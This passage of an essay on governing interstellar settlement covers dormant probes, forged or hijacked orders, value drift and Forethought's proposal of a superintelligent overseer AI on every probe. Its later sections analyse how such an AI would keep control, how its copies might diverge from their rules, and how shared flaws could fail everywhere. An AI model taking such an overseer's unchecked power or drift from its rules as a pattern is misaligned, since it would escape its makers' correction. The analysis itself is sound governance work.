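At 99% of light speed, the part in brackets is about 0.01, so people at home have about one year to reflect for every hundred light-years of distance. The table uses today's distances, allows for the expansion of space, and assumes the probe keeps up its speed.

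| Target | A 99% probe arrives after | Longest reflection if the message is to arrive first | Home's last chance to send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star 100 light-years away | 101 years | 1 year | no limit from expansion |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years | no limit from expansion |
| A galaxy a billion light-years away | about 1 billion years | 10 million years | in about 49 billion years |
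| A galaxy 10 billion light-years away | about 16 billion years | 100 million years | in about 9 billion years |
| A galaxy 16 billion light-years away | about 63 billion years | 160 million years | in about 600 million years |

A slower probe leaves more time to send a radio message or a faster probe that will arrive first. If the probe travels at 80% of light speed, people at home would have 25 years after launch to send a radio message that reaches a star 100 light-years away before the probe does, and 625,000 years if the destination is Andromeda.

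The third column would be a deadline only if the probe had to start developing its site on the day it landed. If home reflects for 10,000 years, its answer will reach any target more than about a million light-years away before the probe does, so only probes in the Milky Way and its near surroundings would have to wait. A probe at a star 100 light-years away would wait for almost the whole 10,000 years, but a star like the Sun burns only about a millionth of its fuel in that time. The more important limit is how long a dormant probe can hold its site and keep its rules intact.

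It also isn't enough for a radio message to arrive first. The message passes each point once, so a probe without a working receiver then will miss it. If a new site takes around 40 years to become useful, as Sandberg and Armstrong estimated, the senders should keep repeating the message until decades after the landing. A probe could also listen in flight, but if it were travelling at 99% of light speed, a signal from home would reach it at 14 times the original wavelength. A signal sent 10,000 years after launch wouldn't catch the probe until a million years after launch.

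Aiming the instructions is harder still. Observers at home see a galaxy ten billion light-years away as it was ten billion years ago, so *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* expects probes to steer themselves, perhaps changing their destination by tens or hundreds of millions of light-years. To cover a region 100 million light-years across at that distance, a beam from home would have to spread over a patch of sky slightly wider than the full Moon.

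### What the expansion of space changes

Expansion hardly affects the time available for reflection. Probes that travel at a constant 99% of light speed can reach galaxies out to about 16.4 billion light-years, and a message sent 160 million years later can still reach all of those galaxies. The instructions might be very old by the time a probe used them, because Ord calculates that even at light speed it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90%.

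Conversation suffers much more. Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* treats the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still cover as a budget. A probe's journey to distance R uses up R/v of it, and each message afterwards uses R. A new settlement and its home can therefore exchange n messages, one after another, only if

R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light-years

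A probe in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, would be about 6 million light-years away and could exchange around 2,770 messages with home. A probe in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. At 5.5 billion light-years, there is time for one report and one reply. Only about 4% of the galaxies within range of a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light are closer than that.

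The home civilization can still send instructions to probes in the seven-eighths or so of galaxies from which they can never report back, but it has to write those instructions without knowing what the probes found. The message would need separate instructions for an empty galaxy, one with bacteria, and one that somebody else already occupies.

### What the builders must settle before launch

A civilization can launch dormant probes before deciding how to use the galaxies, but the probes still need rules about whose instructions to follow. The obvious tool is a digital signature. The civilization keeps a secret key for signing messages, and each probe carries a public key that can check a signature but cannot produce one. This is secure only if a mathematical problem stays hard for as long as the probe waits, which could be billions of years. Alternatively, the civilization and the probe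 could share a secret key, which can authenticate a limited number of messages however much computing power a forger has. But a rival who captured the probe and read its memory could then forge orders to every copy that used the same key.

The builders also have to decide how to treat native life. A reader of Sentient Developments asked how a probe could detect life reliably, and imagined a species of intelligent dust covering a planet, which a probe might mistake for ordinary dust and start mining. A dormant seed on one asteroid disturbs far less than a probe that dismantles everything it reaches. But if the seed guards its site, it may come into conflict with natives who later want to use it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) considers what a civilization should do about younger ones that arise inside its territory. A civilization that lets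 them develop must eventually either cap their technology or bring them into its own system. A probe that may guard a galaxy for a billion years needs a rule for younger civilizations from the start.

The probe also needs rules about force. Sandberg noted in the 2008 survey that one species may see another's police as invaders. A rival's craft might pass through without stopping, or land on an unused asteroid. The builders have to say which of these counts as an attack and how violently the probe may respond.

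The probe also needs a default in case no message ever comes. If it waits forever and the civilization at home goes extinct, everything it has claimed is wasted. If it develops the site after a million years using the instructions it carried at launch, anyone at home who likes those instructions can get their way by blocking agreement on better ones. A default that no party likes best, such as dividing the galaxies among all the value systems that had support at launch, gives people less reason to stall. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a civilization unsure of its values might sensibly make room for the alternatives when a plan cannot be renegotiated later.

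Home could also transmit a regular signal that the debate was still going on. A silence of 10,000 years would then suggest that home had perished, rather than that it was still debating. Any such deadline has to specify whether the years are counted at home or on the probe. At 99% of light speed, a flight that takes 2.5 million years by clocks at home takes only about 360,000 by the probe's.

### Forged orders and a captured home

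Another reader of Sentient Developments wondered whether the easiest way to conquer the galaxy would be to wait for someone else to set up a network of replicators and then hijack it. Dormant probes would be especially vulnerable to this because they are designed to change their purpose when they receive a message. Fixed instructions would prevent a hijacker from changing a probe's purpose by radio, though those instructions may be the wrong ones.

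One remedy is to divide the signing power among ten separately run institutions and require seven of them to sign. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being lost, thieves would have about a one in 110,000 chance of collecting seven keys, and home would have about a 1.3% chance of losing too many keys to send a valid message. Requiring nine signatures would stop almost any thief but would raise that second risk to 26%. Neither threshold would protect against a government that seized all ten institutions at once, and the theft odds don't account for this because they assume each key is stolen independently.

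Rival factions might also send conflicting orders, each with valid signatures. "Obey the latest message" is a poor rule if both the Sun and Alpha Centauri have transmitters in use, because their messages will reach different stars in different orders. Home could number its messages and include in each a short digest of the previous one, so that probes could detect a gap or a fork in the sequence. The safest response to a fork is to do nothing until someone resolves it, but this lets any faction with enough keys block development indefinitely.

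A compulsory delay would protect against short-lived coups. If probes waited 1,000 years before acting on any order, people at home could cancel orders sent by usurpers who lost power within that time. A star like the Sun would burn only about a ten-millionth of its fuel during the wait. The delay would not help against a tyranny that outlasted it, and a regime with ageless rulers and loyal machines could easily last 1,000 years.

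The builders could forbid some orders outright, no matter who issued them, such as any that would create suffering on an enormous scale. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, proposes putting an AI on each probe to enforce a few universal rules and accept updates to them from "legitimate authorities". The difficulty is deciding how easy the rules should be to update. Making it too hard may prevent moral progress, but making it too easy may let rogue actors rewrite the rules, and I see no setting that avoids both dangers.

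 Each ban also narrows what a later reflection may choose, which means settling part of the moral question before launch after all.

### Errors during the wait

The rules could also decay without an attack. The six-hour design needs so few rounds of copying that radiation damage to stored memory over millions of years is a greater danger than copying errors. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* recommends keeping the core information both in error-correcting memory and as inscriptions on very durable material. If three independent copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of the same error, a majority vote among them goes wrong about three times in a trillion. Correcting errors takes energy, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, so a probe can never shut down completely.

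The values of a probe that can learn might drift even if its memory is perfect. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes comparison with a stored original as a check for AI-enforced constitutions, and this could work for probes too. A probe could carry a copy of its original mind and wake it for comparison every thousand years, or before acting on any message.

Checking a copy against the original won't catch a mistake that was already in the original. Forethought points out that if a mission's onboard AIs were identical, they would all share any bug. Using different designs avoids this, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw. If every design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance of losing every galaxy. Using ten means almost a 10% chance of losing some galaxies, but usually only a tenth of them. Using several designs is therefore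 better if a faulty probe ruins only its own site, but worse if it can go on to attack the others.

### Rivals who ignore an undeveloped claim

A rival that lands near a dormant probe and starts building at once will soon have far more industry, so the probe has to wake in time. The timing rule for messages also gives the probe's warning time. Light from a rival's launch arrives D · (1/v − 1) years before the rival does. At 99% of light speed, that is about one year for a launch 100 light-years away. If serious defences take 40 years to build, the probe has enough warning only of launches more than about 4,000 light-years away, and only if it detects them.

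A dormant probe would need defences already in place to hold its claim against closer rivals. A well-defended site has factories, weapons and software for using them, all operating under rules set at launch, so a probe becomes less dormant as it gets better at guarding its claim.

Sandberg noticed a related problem with police probes, according to Sentient Developments. Building them probably looks like building any other replicator, so doing so could set off a race to establish the first interstellar police force. He thought it made sense for the police to announce that they exist without revealing how strong they are. A dormant probe could do this with a beacon that marks its system as taken. Rivals who also want time to reflect have a reason to respect such beacons, because they need others to respect theirs. But a beacon also shows rivals who only want to consume resources where to find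 an undeveloped site.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. Sandberg and colleagues' aestivation hypothesis is that ancient alien civilizations may be doing the same, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. Computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so a civilization can compute more with the same resources if it claims them early and uses them late. The gain would peak in about 1.4 trillion years, when the background temperature reaches its minimum, at up to the factor of 10³⁰ mentioned earlier.

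The hypothesis assumes that some civilizations matured long before ours and can expand over large regions, coordinate internally and hold their territory. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to sleep, and that their sleep is nearly invisible. A fleet of dormant probes must also be able to expand, coordinate and hold territory. Sandberg and colleagues concede that their hypothesis fails if nobody can reliably protect a settled region from invasion. They are more hopeful about coordination. They think decisions made before launch could last even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions partly enforce themselves, but mistaken decisions would last just as well.

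Aestivators stay dormant because they know what they want and can get more of it later. An undecided government would stay dormant to give itself time to decide, but it would get the same gain from waiting. If that gain is real, claiming resources quickly hardly conflicts with taking a long time to decide how to use them. But the size of the gain is disputed, and Ord cites a 2019 paper in which Bennett and colleagues question whether the strategy is useful at all.

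A probe's makers also can't delay its instructions for as long as the probe can store fuel. After about 150 billion years, no message can cross from one group of galaxies to another, so they would have to send their conclusions more than a trillion years before the best time to act on them. Stars also keep burning fuel while a probe is dormant. Sandberg and colleagues expect aestivators to suppress processes that waste resources, which might mean dimming or dismantling stars. That would be a drastic step for a probe to take before receiving its instructions.

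### Bringing the resources home

A government that doubts it could control distant settlers might prefer to send only machines. They could gather energy from other stars or galaxies and send it back, and people at home would decide directly how to use it. With no settlers, there would be no risk of their values drifting, and the machines would not need a plan for a good society.

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* describes how machines might send home the resources of whole galaxies. Sending matter back would be as hard as the original launch, so the machines would convert it to energy and send that home as a laser beam. Stars release energy too slowly, so the machines would strip matter from them and feed it to giant black holes, which could release at most 42% of its mass as energy. The scheme is practical only out to about 5 billion light-years and would bring home between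 1% and 8% of the reachable energy.

Light beamed back to us would lose energy as the universe expands. If a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light started beaming as soon as it landed 5 billion light-years away, the light would lose a little under half its energy before it reached us. From 7.5 billion light-years away, it would lose about five-sixths.

Having distant galaxies do the computing themselves and send home only the results would probably achieve even less. They would have to finish within about 150 billion years, while the universe was still fairly warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies working to that deadline might do only about as much computing as one galaxy could do 500 billion years from now.

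Harvesting sends the energy home, where people can still change their minds about how to use it. But a harvester takes its target apart, along with any life it failed to recognize, while a dormant probe leaves its target much as it was. Harvesting also gives whoever rules at home the output of several hundred million galaxies, so a tyrant would have far more reason to seize power there. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* adds that the beams carrying the energy would closely resemble intergalactic weapons, so other civilizations might reasonably object to them.

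### How much of the conflict dormant probes remove

In the two-period launch model, staying home to reflect is worth about 69, and sending dormant probes that fall back on today's file if home is destroyed is worth almost 70. With no rival, the probes therefore gain less than one point over staying home, and they do worse if hijacking, forgery and decay together add more than about a 1% chance of losing everything.

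This changes if a rival would take 20% of the resources and waste them. Staying home is then worth 55 and launching today's file is worth 60, but dormant probes are still worth almost 70 if they hold their claims. They remain the best choice until their chance of failure reaches about 14%. The case for them therefore depends on their ability to keep rivals out, which is also the least certain part of the design.

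Dormant probes suit some distances much better than others. Around stars within a few thousand light-years, they would idle through most of a long reflection and have little warning of an attack, so they would need to build defences early. But they could still discuss their findings with people at home and have a mistake corrected within centuries or millennia. By the time probes reached Andromeda, a signal carrying the result of a 25,000-year reflection would already be passing through, but sending a question home and getting an answer would take five million years.

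About 77% of the galaxies that a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach are more than 10 billion light-years away. A civilization could launch probes to these galaxies, deliberate at home for 100 million years, and still send instructions that would arrive first, so there is almost no conflict between launching early and deciding late. The instructions would be final, because nobody there could ever ask what they meant or report that something had gone wrong.

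Before launch, the parties would have to agree on who holds the keys that authorize instructions to the probes, how the probes treat native life, when they may use force, and what they do if no instructions arrive. This is much less to agree on than everything a finished civilization might want, and the parties might settle it in decades. But if they disagree about how the galaxies should be used, they have a strong reason to fight over who holds the keys.

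## Continuing moral debate while settlement is under way

Settlers could keep debating what is right while they build. With dormant probes, only people at home would do this. The reader of *For A Deep Reflection* who warned about long chains of unchecked reasoning favoured debate during settlement, and opposed any reflection that would delay expansion by much.

### What settlers could learn

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Kao calls the journey a natural setting for the long reflection. Travellers would spend thousands or millions of years in transit and could reorganize their society as they saw fit. If they decided that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

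A crew on a fast ship would have less time to debate than people at home. A trip of 1,000 light-years at 99% of light speed takes 1,010 years by clocks at home but only about 140 on board. Turning back would also be hard, because a craft like those in the six-hour design carries only enough fuel to stop. A crew that changed its mind would have to land somewhere and build a launcher, which is a large part of what settling involves. Avoiding settlement altogether would require every crew to decide against it. If settling is wrong and each of 1,000 crews has a 90% chance of realizing it, about 100 crews will settle anyway.

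The case is stronger once the settlers have arrived. Separate societies can try different ways of living, and if they come to agree, their agreement is better evidence than a consensus among people who influence one another. Suppose each society has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If two independently reach the same answer, it has an 84% chance of being right, and if three do, 93%. Colonies that started with the same textbooks and AI advisers would share many errors, so the real figures would be lower.

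Continuing the debate during settlement also avoids the difficulty of enforcing a ban on launches. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) observes that before the fifteenth century Europeans as a whole had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet small groups crossed it anyway.

### Christiano's plan to separate argument from rivalry

How well settlers debate moral questions will depend on what else they are doing. In the 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and from each other, and resolving disagreements. "Competition" covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

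Christiano worries that people who compete will become the kind of people who can win a fight, hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and adopt whatever ideas spread best. A colony that spends a century trying to outbuild its neighbour may end up with the values that helped it compete.

Rivals could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any economic growth that might give one side an advantage later. Christiano instead proposes letting the competition continue while keeping it from influencing the deliberation. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each have an AI that makes money, fights if it must and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob would work out what they want, and later tell their AIs how to use whatever the AIs had won. In space, the AIs could claim stars while Alice and Bob were still deliberating.

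Christiano doesn't expect debate to be cleanly separated from competition. Bob may teach Alice something or manipulate her, and the two can look much alike. Power also affects what people will agree to. Alice and Bob would gladly promise to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up stronger, but if they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may have won before they promise anything.

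Competition also discourages some bad thinking, as Christiano concedes. If it had no effect on who holds resources, a community with terrible habits of reasoning could keep its galaxies forever. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, suspects that few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure, and thinks failures of deliberation could easily lose more than half of all potential value. Christiano estimates a 10% loss from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Both sets of figures are guesses, but even 20% is a thousand times the share of galaxies that a million-year wait would make unreachable.

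A reader asked Christiano what would happen once ships had left for places that could never exchange messages again. The reader suggested that each ship could carry copies of its leaders' minds, or of everyone they might want to consult. Ships might also carry enough information to work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck. Christiano was broadly optimistic about all of these ideas. He thought anyone could buy a share in every ship and send a trusted delegate, such as a copy of an emulated mind.

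Christiano expects much of the deliberation to happen before departure. Minds running on computers might think a million times faster than biological humans, so a year's delay could give them a million years of thought. He thinks they would probably have reached a "grand compromise" by launch that let groups continue the debate separately. Biological humans would have perhaps only ten years to a generation, and he is unsure they would get even that. His plan therefore gives only limited support for leaving while the main questions are still open.

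### A question that takes 2,000 years to answer

Suppose two colonies, Ash and Birch, are 1,000 light-years apart and have the same laws and the same unresolved disagreement about population ethics. The people of Ash want to create large numbers of simple, mildly contented minds, and they ask the people of Birch for their opinion.

| Year | At Ash | At Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People send the question | Nobody knows about the plan |
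| 100 | They lose patience and create a million minds, whose number doubles every century | Nobody knows about the plan |
| 1,000 | There are about 500 million of the new minds | The question arrives; people reply that such thin lives make the world worse |
| 2,000 | The objection arrives; there are about 500 billion of the new minds, and they can vote | People are still waiting to hear how Ash responded |
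| 3,000 | People have lived with their decision for 1,000 years | Ash's response arrives |

By the time Birch's objection to creating certain minds reaches Ash, those minds make up most of Ash's voters. They will probably take the objection as a claim that they should never have existed.

Waiting for the answer would have taken Ash about 80 human generations. Suppose a society has a 5% chance each century of abandoning its current view on such a question. The exchange works as intended only if Ash still holds the view it had when it sent its question 2,000 years earlier, and Birch still holds the view it sent back 1,000 years earlier. The chance of both is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. It would be 86% for colonies 100 light-years apart and about one in five million for colonies 10,000 light-years apart.

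The two colonies might also stop understanding each other's language. *Language Development During Interstellar Travel* (McKenzie and Punske, 2020) reports that most of the Great Vowel Shift, which changed nearly every English vowel, took less than 200 years. Shakespeare would have had to learn a different language to understand Chaucer read aloud. The Polynesians started with one language and ended up with several mutually unintelligible ones, even though many of their islands kept in touch. Settlers could send dictionaries with their messages, so language change is an easier problem than moral change, which can leave a perfectly translated argument resting on premises that nobody at Ash still accepts.

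Even fast communication doesn't guarantee that values stay close. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures from 1981 to 2022, and found that 27 of 40 values had diverged despite television and the internet. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in children. In the latest, 18% and 49% did. Divergence on the values that moved furthest apart levelled off in the later surveys, and neighbouring countries became more alike, so the study doesn't show that separate societies drift apart forever.

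*The Ĝ Infrared Search* argues that colonies can't act as a single culture once signals between them take much of a lifetime to arrive, or much longer than cultures take to change. Settlers who lived for a million years might avoid the first limit, but their cultures could still change while a message was travelling.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated alien civilizations that arise independently in the Milky Way and join an existing group only if its signals reach them before they mature. In most versions the galaxy ended up with several groups, and even one very old civilization could not unite them. Human colonies would have a better start, since their founders could give them all the same norms before the colonists left. Forgan adds that a group may discard its treaties as its membership and circumstances change.

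To digital minds running at a million times human speed, the 2,000 years between question and answer would feel like two billion. A comment on the LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* replies that an AI that wants to communicate can wait, and that an uploaded human need not run at top speed. Waiting works if everyone nearby slows down too, but a colony could lose a great deal if its neighbours keep building at full speed.

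Christiano's delegates could shorten the delay. If a copy of a Birch philosopher lived at Ash, it could object on the day somebody proposed the plan. But the copy would represent Birch as it was at least 1,000 years earlier, and might have picked up Ash's values by living there.

### What a later argument cannot undo

If the people of Ash decide that Birch was right, they can stop creating simple minds, but they can't undo the creation of the 500 billion who already exist. Those minds have lives and plans, and a claim to keep them. Changing the law may also require their votes, and people created through a moral mistake have good reason to defend it.

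Settlers cannot undo some uses of resources if they later change their moral views. If they burn a star's fuel and then learn that they should have saved it for a colder universe, they can save only what is left. If their machines dismantle a planet and they later conclude that its bacteria mattered, they cannot bring the bacteria back.

A colony's rulers may also shut out further moral debate by blocking outside broadcasts or building AIs to enforce a fixed constitution. If defence is strong, nobody outside could force them to reconsider. If each colony has a 1% chance of closing itself off for good every thousand years, about 63% will have done so after 100,000 years. The colonies that remain open may not be the ones that spread, since settlers who value expansion for its own sake may have an advantage at the frontier.

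The Nautilus article on colonization predicts that evolution and deliberate redesign will turn separated populations of settlers into different species with different kinds of minds. One species might then wonder whether another is conscious or can suffer, and feel no obligation towards it. An appeal for mercy would achieve little if its listeners thought it came from a machine with no feelings.

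*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that planning for the cosmic future should include the risk of suffering, but warns that people may take such sceptical arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. By Ord's figures, delaying it by a few thousand years would matter far less than preventing it.

### Ways to keep mistakes correctable

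Founders could require every colony to accept a few commitments before it leaves, such as rules against torture and slavery. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario about managing advanced AI, a reader points out that, according to the scenario's supplement on space governance, even very advanced AIs might have to think hard to define "torture" and "slavery". The reader asks why AIs able to do that couldn't settle the rest of moral philosophy with slightly more time. One of the scenario's authors replied that using AIs this way is basically right, but that making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

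The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* suggests that settlements without a common capital could stay connected through shared technical standards, trusted archives, duties of rescue and open channels. It cites the Hanseatic League, a group of merchant cities united for trade and protection. This assumes that members benefit from staying compatible. A base on Mars might need parts or rescue from its neighbours, but Ash could ignore Birch for 10,000 years without losing anything except access to Birch's views.

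Settlers could also leave large regions undeveloped until the debate has gone further. In the two-period launch model, sending today's file everywhere was worth 60 and waiting was worth 69. Settling half the galaxies now and reserving the rest for the better file would be worth about 65. Settling only 1% now would raise the total to about 69, so the reserve should be very large.

Reserving a region, even for a million years, sacrifices little, but the plan works only if nobody trespasses. If 1,000 neighbouring colonies each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance per century of entering the reserve, the chance that at least one will do so within 10,000 years is 63%. Dormant probes could guard the reserve, but its protection would then depend on whoever controlled the probes.

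Colonies with different moral views might trade, but over intergalactic distances this works only if someone on the spot can verify and enforce the deal, or if both sides exchange everything before they separate. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl may be unable to tell from a distance whether Andy's computers are running copies of him or just more hedonium. Even if he could, he would have kept his side of the bargain for more than two million years before he learned that Andy had cheated.

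Designers could try to create colonists, or AI systems to advise them, that never stop reflecting. They would first have to know what good reflection looks like, and Dai doubts that anyone does. He compares changes in how people reason to changes in fashion, which can drift a long way without improving. It might be safer to limit what colonies can make permanent. Christiano favours restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, because he thinks locking in a poor view is the main way people would lose value through avoidable errors. But such a limit would itself be a permanent commitment, and some colonists will want to keep their current values for good.

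### Which questions can wait

A moral question has to be answered before launch if the settlers' first actions would irreversibly decide it. Other questions can wait, as long as the settlers keep enough resources and freedom to act on the answers.

| Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|
| Which minds may settlers create, and what rights do those minds have from their first day? | What kinds of life are best for people who already exist? |
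| What counts as torture or slavery? | How should a colony weigh equality against total happiness? |
| May machines dismantle a planet that has bacteria? | What should settlers build from lifeless rock? |
| Which regions stay undeveloped, and who may open them? | What should people eventually do with those regions? |
| May a colony's rulers make its values permanent or block outside messages? | Which moral theory is correct? |

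Christiano thinks it would be hard to understand space settlement well enough in advance to divide everything up fairly. He finds it more plausible that rivals would agree on a process for deciding that leaves room for surprises. The process would then belong in the first column and most of its conclusions in the second.

Part of the debate over population ethics can continue after launch. In the earlier example, the totalist and the critical-level theorist disagreed about the population of 1,000, but both considered the population of 50 better than an empty world. Settlers could start with the 50 and keep arguing, because they can add people later but can't justly remove them. The totalist would lose half the possible value while the argument lasted, but that is a small loss if the argument takes 10,000 years and the galaxies last for billions. Before launch, the two sides would need to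 agree only on how many people each colony may create and how well off those people must be. Every colony would have to keep to that agreement, including those 1,000 light-years from anyone who might object.

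## An AI overseer on every probe

Settlers 1,000 light-years from anyone who might object will keep a founding agreement only if someone on the spot enforces it. In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to do this. The AI would enforce a short code in the new colony, leave the settlers alone in everything else, and copy itself onto any probe they launched. Forethought calls it a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

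### Why punishment would come too late

Governments on Earth can punish most crimes after they happen. If settlers in Andromeda conquered their neighbours, people in the Milky Way would see it 2.5 million years later, and a fleet travelling at 99% of light speed would need slightly longer than that to arrive, which would give the conquerors five million years to prepare. Forethought doubts that anyone would send the fleet, since punishing a distant galaxy would take a lot of resources and each of its neighbours would rather strengthen its own defences.

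Past empires held together only if messages could cross them within about three months, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Forethought therefore wants an overseer in every inhabited star system that can stop violations before they happen.

The code would forbid seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. Along with the property rule, it would limit racing, so that settlers didn't burn up stars just to claim the next ones sooner. The ban on destroying the universe covers the galaxy-wide disasters that Stone describes, which would leave nobody to punish those responsible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. The ban on suffering needs local enforcement because strong defences would let a cruel colony keep its neighbours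 out.

Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that, with so many colonies, some will go badly wrong. If 20 billion galaxies each held a million settled systems, and each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever creating enormous suffering, about 20,000 would. Forethought makes an exception for disasters like vacuum decay, which no number of reckless colonies can cause if they are physically impossible.

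### How the overseer would keep control

The overseer would need what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat anyone else in the colony. To keep that advantage, it would monitor industry as it grew and check that every new superintelligent AI either shared its goals or could not interfere. It would also audit how settlers used computers and other resources, and hold back any probe that lacked a copy of the overseer or broke the limits on racing.

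Settlers could also ask an overseer to enforce contracts. In the earlier example, Earl couldn't tell from Earth whether Andy was keeping his promise in Andromeda, but an overseer there could check Andy's computers and make him comply. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that overseers might collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens.

If the first probe carries a sound overseer, and sound overseers release only probes that carry sound copies, every later colony will have a sound overseer too. A single failure removes this guarantee for all the colonies that follow from it. In the six-hour design, one star has enough energy to send probes to every galaxy in range. An early failure, while most galaxies are still empty, could therefore be far worse than one after they have owners who can defend them.

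Even within one star system, the overseer could not act as a single mind. Henry (2026) points out in *The Speed of Light Divides* that to a mind thinking a million times faster than a human, the tenth of a second a signal takes to travel halfway around Earth would feel like a day. The seven hours light takes to reach the Kuiper belt would feel like 800 years. The overseer would need copies near everything it guarded, and Henry argues that copies become different minds as soon as they learn different things.

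Henry compares this to the Hudson's Bay Company, which ran a fur trade across a continent even though it took about a year to send a question and get an answer. London issued standing orders, and the people at the trading posts used their own judgement until they no longer fully served London. Copies of the overseer in different galaxies could diverge for millions of years. Resetting each copy to a stored original would prevent that, but it would also erase whatever the copy had learned about new weapons. Designers would have to keep the overseer's rules fixed while letting its knowledge grow, but the two may be hard to separate because deciding whether something counts as suffering takes both.

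### A short wait, then many kinds of settlement

Forethought would accept a delay while designers chose the overseer's rules, perhaps until scientists knew which disasters were possible. After that, settlers with very different values could leave without first agreeing on how the galaxies should be used.

In the two-period launch model, when a wrong file did harm worth −200, launching today's file had an expected value of −20 and waiting was worth 18. If overseers always blocked the harm, so that a wrong file only wasted its galaxies, launching now would be worth 60. If they blocked it half the time, it would be worth 20. Reflecting first and then launching with perfect overseers would be worth 69, so overseers reduce the need for reflection but don't remove it.

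The overseer has to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or set off a galaxy-wide disaster. Very slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, could leave earlier. Forethought admits that nobody knows where the line between these two groups lies, and warns against sending overseers afterwards, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

| Decide before launch | Revise or decide later |
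|---|---|
| The overseer's design and how it keeps control | How settlers govern themselves and what they build |
| The first version of the prohibitions | Additions to the prohibitions |
| Who may change the code, and who has a vote | Responses to newly discovered dangers |
| Who owns which stars and galaxies | Trades and contracts between owners |
| When, if ever, the overseers switch off | Which public goods to fund |

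Forethought imagines everyone voting for a new prohibition and every overseer then adopting it. But settlers in about seven-eighths of the galaxies could never get a vote back to the Milky Way. People in the Milky Way and nearer galaxies would make laws for everyone else, until the expansion of the universe left the distant settlements unable to receive their messages too.

Warnings would also arrive late. If someone near the Sun discovered a new way to destroy the universe, settlers in Andromeda would have 2.5 million years to discover it themselves before the warning reached their overseer. Forethought doesn't expect many such surprises, because it thinks people will have finished most of the relevant science before they leave. Updates to the overseer would then matter less, though finishing the science first means leaving later. A civilization that left after only a few decades would rely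 on updates much more.

### A code that could last forever

Forethought concedes that installing the overseers is itself a lock-in. It proposes reflecting carefully before adopting any final version of the code and keeping the code as narrow as possible. It compares this with turning everything into hedonium, which would end diversity, and with letting a wise AI make every important decision, which would end most freedom. Overseers may lock in less than either, but staying home for another thousand years would lock in even less.

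A narrow code also permits a lot of waste. *AI 2040* is a scenario whose rules for space also forbid slavery and torture. In the online discussion of it, one reader objected that dogmatic settlers could follow those rules and still lose most of the value their galaxies might have had. Another expected dogmas to change within a few thousand years at most, and argued that religious toleration has worked better than most alternatives, including religious war. But a third pointed out that believers could tell an AI to keep them faithful, and that others might do the same to prove their own loyalty. An overseer enforcing Forethought's code would have no reason to stop them.

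One suggested remedy was to forbid people from making permanent commitments when they don't understand what they are giving up. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A defender of the narrow rules replied that *AI 2040* needed a deal that an intelligent reader could see was fair from one paragraph, and nobody has yet written that paragraph for extrapolated volition.

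### One flaw in every colony

Forethought says the overseers must be 100% reliable, which it defines in a footnote as far fewer than one expected failure across all of space and time. With 2 × 10¹⁶ settled systems, keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would require each overseer to have at most a 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ chance of ever failing.

Redundancy could achieve this for random faults. Four independent safeguards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, would all fail only once in 10²⁴ cases. But backups don't help against a bug that every copy shares, and giving different colonies different designs has the same drawback as it did for dormant probes. One system with a faulty design may be enough to allow a disaster that spreads at light speed.

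Putting several designs on the same probe might work better. If three designs each had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, and any two could overrule the third, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%. The three would have to be evenly matched, or a faulty one might overpower the others. They would also share any mistake in the code itself.

Some mistakes might show up before launch if people increased their resources tenfold at a time inside the solar system, with overseers in place, and looked for new problems at each step. This would test how overseers handle rich and powerful people, but not how they behave after a million years alone.

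### Surveillance and the guarantee of narrow enforcement

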